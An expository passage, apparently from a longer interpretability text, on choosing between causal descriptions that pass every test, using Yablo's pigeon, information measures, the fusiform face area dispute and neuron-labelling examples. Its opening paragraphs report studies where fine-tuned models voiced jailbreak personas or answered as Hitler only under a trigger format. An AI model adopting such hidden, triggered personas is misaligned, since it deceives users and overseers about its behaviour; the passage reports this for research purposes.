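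Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, for wrong answers in a single subject. In their reasoning, some of these models then sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or characters from well-known attempts to get round ChatGPT's rules. Nobody had taught them these descriptions, and a narrow self-description would have mentioned only wrong answers in that subject. The reasoning fits what the latents suggest, but the personas appeared on only some prompts, and a model can mention a character without that character being the reason for its answer.

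A model's self-description can also depend on the same conditions as its behaviour. In another experiment from *Weird Generalization*, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a prompt didn't ask for that format, the model called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. Dubiński and colleagues found that when a prompt did ask for it, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. A user who asked for the model's name without requesting the format would have got an answer that fit its behaviour in ordinary chats but didn't reveal that it could also answer as Hitler.

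## Choosing when several descriptions pass every test

Two descriptions can both pass every test because both are true. A unit that fires on every punctuation mark does fire on commas, so no input will refute "fires on commas". Philosophers of causation have argued since the early 1990s about which description to use in such cases, usually with a pigeon as their example.

### The pigeon and the scarlet target

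In 1992, Stephen Yablo introduced a pigeon named Sophie who has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. When someone shows her a scarlet target, she pecks. The target was both scarlet and red, but "she pecked because it was scarlet" leaves out that she would also have pecked at a crimson one. "She pecked because it was coloured" is worse, since she ignores blue targets.

Yablo's answer is proportionality, the requirement that a cause be described with neither more nor less detail than makes a difference to the effect. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, he says that a cause should be "required" for its effect and "enough" for it. He makes this exact by saying that one candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Of scarlet, red and coloured, only red passes both tests. Red screens off scarlet,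 because Sophie would still have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet, so scarlet wasn't required. "Coloured" doesn't screen off red, because she would have ignored a coloured target that wasn't red, so being coloured wasn't enough.

*Proportionality in Causation, Part I* quotes Yablo as saying that the more proportional of two candidate causes is "normally" preferable, but in 1992 he didn't make proportionality a condition for being a cause. Christian List and Peter Menzies later adopted the stricter view that a cause must be proportional, which implies that the scarlet colour didn't cause the pecking.

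Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, treats the choice as a matter of degree. He says a causal claim can go wrong through falsity, by asserting a dependence that doesn't exist, or through omission, by failing to represent one that does. "Coloured targets make her peck" is false. "Scarlet targets make her peck" is true, since changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop the pecking, but it omits the other reds that make her peck. Among true claims, he recommends the one that represents more of the dependence.

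Woodward treats stability as a criterion separate from proportionality. A causal relationship is more stable the more it continues to hold when background conditions change. Suppose researchers have tested Sophie only in daylight. "Pecks at targets painted red" and "pecks at targets that look red to her" then fit equally well, and they are equally proportional because neither includes more unnecessary detail than the other. If she also pecks at white targets under a red lamp, the second description is more stable because only it still holds under the new lighting.

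Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, argue that stability combines two virtues, breadth and guidance. Breadth is roughly the range of circumstances in which a claim holds, and guidance is roughly how much information the claim gives about which circumstances those are. For example, adding "when monsters are near" to "collects shields" improves its guidance.

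### Counting bits

Proportionality is easier to apply when it can be measured. In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues use information theory to measure how specific a cause is to its effect. *Comparing Causes* (2017) applies the same approach to proportionality and stability.

Suppose Sophie sees one of eight equally likely shades. Four are reds, and she pecks only at those. Before seeing the target, an observer would give even odds on a peck, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A description $C$ of the target carries as much information about the effect $E$ as it removes from that uncertainty:

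$$I(C;E) = H(E) - H(E \mid C), \qquad H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

Here $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about the effect before the observer knows $C$, and $H(E \mid C)$ is the average uncertainty left afterward. The same formula for $H$ also measures how detailed the description is.

| What the observer learns about the target | Detail | Information about pecking | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact shade | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
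| Whether it is red | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Whether it is scarlet | 0.54 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |
| That it is coloured | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The exact shade and redness each remove all uncertainty about whether she pecks, but two of the three bits in the exact shade are irrelevant to that. "Whether it is scarlet" leaves some uncertainty because the answer "no" covers three shades that she pecks at and four that she ignores. "Coloured" has no excess detail because it gives no information about the shade.

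Because the shade settles whether the target is red, its information splits into two parts:

$$I(\text{shade};E) = I(\text{red};E) + I(\text{shade};E \mid \text{red})$$

The last term is what the shade adds once we know whether the target is red. It is zero here, which Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. A researcher can test for this without any calculation by keeping the target red and varying its shade. Swapping a full stop for a question mark is the same kind of test for a punctuation unit. *Autonomy generalised* points out that irrelevance can also be partial, with some finer details mattering and others not.

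The last term can never be negative, so a broad description never carries more information than the detailed one it summarises. The reason to prefer "red" over the exact shade must therefore be economy, which is also the reason for judging dictionaries by description length. In *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, Gebharter and Eronen (2023) use measures of this kind to ask whether higher-level causes such as mental states can be autonomous from lower-level ones, and find that proportionality is irrelevant to that question.

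Griffiths and colleagues also show that their measure is undefined until someone assigns a probability to each state of the cause. If 95% of the targets are red, redness carries only 0.29 bits about pecking, and if all of them are red it carries none, just like "coloured". If the only targets are scarlet and cyan, "whether it is scarlet" carries as much as "whether it is red". Sophie responds to each colour in the same way in all these cases, so anyone who claims that one description is more informative than another needs to state the range of inputs, and preferably how common each one is.

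### Objections and replies

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected in 2012 that a cause can be more specific than its effect requires and still be the cause. In their example, $X$ determines $Y$, and $Y$ is 6 whether $X$ is 3 or 22. If $X$ is 3, it would be absurd to deny that this caused $Y$ to be 6 just because 22 would have had the same effect.

This is a good reason not to use proportionality as a test of truth. Woodward replies that his version isn't affected, because the rule linking $X$ to $Y$ represents the whole dependence, and he doesn't require each value of the cause to have its own effect. But he accepts that proportionality then permits the broad description without requiring it, because a rule that lists what Sophie does at every shade represents her behaviour as fully as "she pecks at red" does. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* notes that this appears to remove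 any preference for generality. Restoring that preference requires penalising unneeded detail, as the comparison in bits does.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, raises the more awkward problem that the verdict depends on which alternatives one allows. If the only options are a scarlet target and a cyan one, Sophie always pecks at scarlet and never at cyan, so "scarlet" matches the effect perfectly and "red" has no advantage. Requiring a description to cover every possibility would bring in the other reds, but also anything else that might make Sophie peck, such as food, a tickle under the chin or a current applied to her cerebellum. The broadest description would then be "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or a current", which hardly explains why she pecked this time.

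Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability doesn't help either. The long list looks less stable than "red" because each route to a peck needs its own background conditions, such as enough light to see a target. But adding those conditions to the list makes it hold whatever the background.

People who label units face the same temptation. A researcher could write "commas, the word *belt*, and anything in Korean" to cover every firing in her sample. The label would score perfectly on that sample but wouldn't explain why the unit might fire on a new input.

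Woodward answers that red targets, food and tickling should be separate variables, because an experimenter can change each without changing the others and each works through a different pathway. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* replies that this requires a precise way to count pathways. It also considers a rule that a description may group only similar things, but that rule would need a standard of similarity. In its example, adapted from Verónica Gómez Sánchez, a pigeon pecks at both red and yellow, and physicists discover that all red and yellow objects, and no others, reflect a special kind of photon. If the pigeon's eye detects only the light's frequency, the discovery doesn't make "red or yellow" a better explanation of why she pecks.

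The relevant similarity is therefore in how the system processes its inputs. For example, "yellow or green" looks like an arbitrary pair to a person, but it is a single property for a maze agent in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work that reads only the green grid of each picture. If a unit responds to two things by separate routes, reporting two descriptions is more informative than searching for a phrase that covers both.

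McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, objects that ordinary causal claims are rarely proportional. We say that hemlock killed Socrates, although another poison would have killed him too, and that the dog's bark woke the baby, although a slammed door would have done the same. A strict proportionality rule makes these claims false. It also gives the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock that breaks a window, and Billy would have thrown the rock if she hadn't. The rule implies that Suzy's throw didn't break the window, because the window would have broken anyway.

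McDonnell concludes that proportionality is a guide to better explanations, though other considerations can outweigh it, and that a cause need not be proportional to its effect. This seems right, and it matters for language models because they also have backup components. In GPT-2, the heads that copy "John" are a cause of the answer, even though later heads partly compensate when someone removes them.

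A description can also pass the test by naming something that merely accompanies the cause. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* gives the example of a coin hitting the floor. The sound depends on the coin's size and shape, but among ordinary coins, value goes with size and shape so reliably that it may carry just as much information about the sound. "Its value caused the sound" could then pass the test. To rule this out, one would have to mint a coin of the same size and shape but a different value, and drop it. The probabilities in the calculation should therefore come from experiments that vary each property separately, whenever possible.

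In The Brains Blog's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo raise a different objection, that Woodward's criterion rules out descriptions that are simpler but lose a little information. Suppose Sophie ignores maroon, which makes up 1% of the targets, while other reds make up 49%. "She pecks at red" is now strictly false, yet it keeps 93% of the information that the exact shade carries. For most purposes the simpler description is good enough, provided that whoever uses it mentions the maroon exception, but it would not be if the rare exception were the dangerous case.

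### The right detail for the question

The best description also depends on what someone wants to explain. Suppose Sophie pecks fast at scarlet and crimson and slowly at the other two reds. Knowing whether a color is red is still enough to predict whether she pecks. But predicting how she pecks now involves three outcomes, since she can peck fast, peck slowly or not peck at all, with 1.5 bits of uncertainty between them. Knowing the exact shade removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing only whether the color is red leaves half a bit.

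Angela Potochnik argued in 2010 that explanations at different levels offer different kinds of generality, and that each kind suits different circumstances of inquiry. A broad explanation isn't better just because it covers more cases, since it may cover cases that nobody was asking about. Sober had gone further in 1999, when he put the choice between more and less detail down to "matter[s] of taste", as Ross reports in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective*.

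The choice depends on the facts more than the word "taste" suggests. A researcher may choose whether to ask about Sophie's pecking or its speed, but the bird's behaviour then determines whether the shade matters. Similarly, if a punctuation unit fires slightly more strongly on commas, "punctuation" may be the best description of when it fires, but explaining how strongly it fires requires naming the particular mark.

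### Lumping and splitting

Scientists face a similar choice when they decide how many kinds of thing there are. Lumpers group cases under one heading, and splitters divide them. An old dispute in the philosophy of mind shows how easily a comparison can go wrong when we lump the cases on one side and split those on the other.

Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that a person and an octopus can both be hungry although their brains are very different, so hunger can't be any one kind of brain state. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that this compares a broad psychological category with narrow neural ones. Human and octopus hunger also differ in detail, for example in what the animals do to get food. Neuroscientists often identify the same brain area in different species despite many differences in detail. Bechtel and Mundale argue that psychological and neural categories match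 much more closely when both are broad or both are narrow.

The same mismatch is a risk in work on language models. Li and colleagues' medical-advice and insecure-code models had almost unrelated directions for misalignment. The two models may also behave differently, because "misaligned" is a broad label, and Domingues and colleagues showed that models with equal misalignment scores often misbehave in different ways. Before saying that one behaviour has two internal forms, a researcher should check that it is still one behaviour when described in detail comparable to that of a direction, which is an exact list of numbers.

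Bechtel and Mundale's advice can also make agreement too easy. Someone who keeps adjusting the level of detail on both sides until they match learns very little from the match. It is safer to fix the levels before looking inside the models, for instance by deciding how different two behaviours must be to count separately.

Dividing kinds by mechanism seems more objective. On this view, a category should be split if different mechanisms produce its members, and two categories should be lumped if one mechanism produces both. Memory is a standard example of splitting. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still got better with practice at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Copy suppression is an example of lumping, because it replaced separate labels for what attention heads did to names and to repeated sequences.

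Carl Craver argued in 2009 that mechanisms alone can't settle such questions, because someone still has to decide when two mechanisms are of the same type and where one ends and another begins. Craver thinks those decisions partly reflect what people want to explain. For example, if a second head suppresses repeated words slightly differently, whether it has the same mechanism depends on whether one ignores the difference. The evidence still limits the choice. Once the first head turned out to suppress other repeated words too, "suppresses names" was no longer a reasonable description of everything the first head does.

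### Faces or expertise

Neuroscientists have had this kind of dispute for more than 25 years about a small region on the underside of the brain. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned 15 people as they looked at pictures. In 12 of them, an area in the fusiform gyrus was more active for faces than for common objects. In further tests, the area responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands. The researchers named it the fusiform face area.

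Isabel Gauthier and her colleagues proposed a broader description, that the area might serve expert discrimination, the ability to distinguish very similar members of a familiar category. Most people have this expertise with faces, but few have it with houses or hands. Comparing faces with houses therefore can't show which description is right, just as CoinRun's original levels couldn't show whether the agent's goal was the coin or the right-hand end.

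The input that separates the descriptions is a non-face object that the viewer knows extremely well. In 1999, Gauthier's team trained people to recognise greebles, invented figures with a body and a few protruding parts. After training, the face area in the right hemisphere responded more to upright greebles than to upside-down ones. In 2000, the team scanned experts on birds and on cars. The right face area responded more to birds in the bird experts and to cars in the car experts, and people's scores on a separate skill test predicted the size of the difference.

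Both results have other possible explanations. Greebles look rather like faces. In a 2011 replication, Brants, Wagemans and Op de Beeck trained eight people for ten hours. They found the difference between upright and inverted greebles before training, and training didn't increase it. Experts may also pay more attention to what they love. Harel and colleagues found in 2010 that cars raised activity across much of the visual system in car experts, and that most of this increase disappeared when the cars were irrelevant to the task.

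The expertise account has survived some of these challenges. One worry was that ordinary scans blur neighbouring patches of brain together, so a response to cars next to the face area could seem to come from inside it. In 2012, McGugin and colleagues used a much finer scan and still found responses to cars that increased with people's expertise. These responses were centred on the spot that responded most to faces. A 2019 meta-analysis by Burns, Arnold and Bukach also supported an effect of expertise in the face area.

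A response to cars in the face area doesn't show that the area helps people recognise them. In 2004, Grill-Spector, Knouf and Kanwisher compared brain activity with success on individual trials. The face area was more active when people correctly identified a face. When car experts identified cars, their success correlated with activity in other regions instead.

Brain damage provides a stronger test. If one mechanism serves both faces and other expert discrimination, someone who can no longer recognise faces should have trouble becoming an expert on greebles. Rezlescu and colleagues trained two such patients in 2014. Both learned greebles normally but did very badly on an equivalent course with faces, and one lacked a normally working face area in the right hemisphere. However, a few sessions with greebles may not produce the kind of expertise a birdwatcher has after twenty years.

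Electrical stimulation supports the same conclusion. In 2012, Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the area in a patient who already had electrodes in place for epilepsy. The face of the man in front of him seemed to change into someone else's, while other objects changed little. In 2017, Schalk and colleagues reported a patient who saw facial features appear on ordinary objects during stimulation. Each report describes only one patient, but the effects are hard to explain if the area has no special role in seeing faces.

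Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs reported in 2023 that artificial networks trained to recognise faces were a worse starting point for fine discrimination of other things, such as kinds of car, than networks trained to categorise objects in general. If brains are similar in this respect, it would be surprising if car experts used a face system to tell cars apart.

The "face cells" in monkey cortex may respond to a more general visual property, with faces as its strongest examples. In 2006, Tsao and colleagues found that 97% of the visually responsive cells they recorded in one patch of monkey cortex were selective for faces. In 2023, Vinken and colleagues showed such cells hundreds of other objects. The cells responded in a graded way, and the pattern of responses predicted how strongly each cell preferred faces. Features learned by networks trained on objects in general accounted for this pattern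 better than simple shape or colour did. The label "face cell" may therefore resemble a label written from a latent's top ten firings.

The dispute is still open but has narrowed. Few people doubt that the area is important for recognising faces. There is reasonable evidence that it also responds to things people know well, but much less evidence that people need it to tell those things apart. "Responds only to faces" is therefore too narrow a description of its activity, and "serves expert discrimination in general" goes beyond the evidence about its use. Much of the argument came from using evidence about the area's activity to dispute claims about its use, or the reverse.

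### A procedure

If several descriptions pass every test, a researcher should first write down what she wants to explain and over what range of inputs. She can then prefer the description that includes every detail that matters over that range and no others. She can check for missing details by comparing cases that the description groups together, and for unnecessary ones by comparing cases on either side of its boundary.

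Suppose her question is when a unit fires in English news articles, and she gets these results:

| Mark | Share of cases on which the unit fires |
|---|---|
| Comma | 97% |
| Semicolon | 96% |
| Colon | 95% |
| Full stop | 4% |
| Question mark | 3% |

"Punctuation" loses an important distinction, because it groups commas with full stops and the unit responds to them very differently. "Comma" adds an unnecessary distinction between commas and semicolons, which produce almost the same response. "Comma, semicolon or colon" fits the results, but as a list it gives her no reason to expect anything in particular from a dash. "A mark inside a sentence" fits the same results and predicts that dashes will activate the unit, so she should test some. If they don't activate it, she can keep the list, which is less informative but correct.

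Next she changes the background, for example to computer code, poetry or French. If the pattern holds, she can state a wider range. If it fails in code, she should add "in prose" to the description or report the two settings separately. She also looks for properties that always appeared with these marks, such as a following lower-case letter, and varies them independently, as with the specially made coin.

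Sometimes a simpler description loses a little accuracy, as "pecks at red" does for a pigeon that ignores maroon. A researcher can still use it if she says how often it fails and on which cases. If two descriptions remain equal on every criterion, she should report both, because choosing the more natural-sounding one would lead readers to think she had evidence against the other.

### Wording the finding

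A good report of a finding includes the description, the range tested, the rivals excluded and the rivals still standing. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent can serve as an example. "The agent wants to go right" is short, but it claims a goal that the tests didn't establish and doesn't say where it applies. A better version would be:

> In CoinRun, this agent moves right. It did so in levels like those it trained on, in levels with the coin in a random place, and on all 114 occasions when it reached a wall it could pass through. These results rule out "goes to the coin" and "goes to the wall" as descriptions of its main behaviour. They don't distinguish "tries to get as far right as possible" from "presses the right-hand key", and the agent may still have a weak tendency to go for the coin. The tests covered only the agent's behaviour, so they don't show what it represents, and other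 agents with the same training may differ.

The verb "moves" keeps the first sentence true whichever of the two remaining descriptions is right. Readers can use the number of wall encounters to work out how common exceptions could still be. The remark about representation matters because the agent's critic did respond to the wall.

Listing the surviving descriptions also helps the next researcher see what to test. If the agent detoured left to get further right, she could remove "presses the right-hand key" from the list and change "moves right" to "tries to get as far right as possible".
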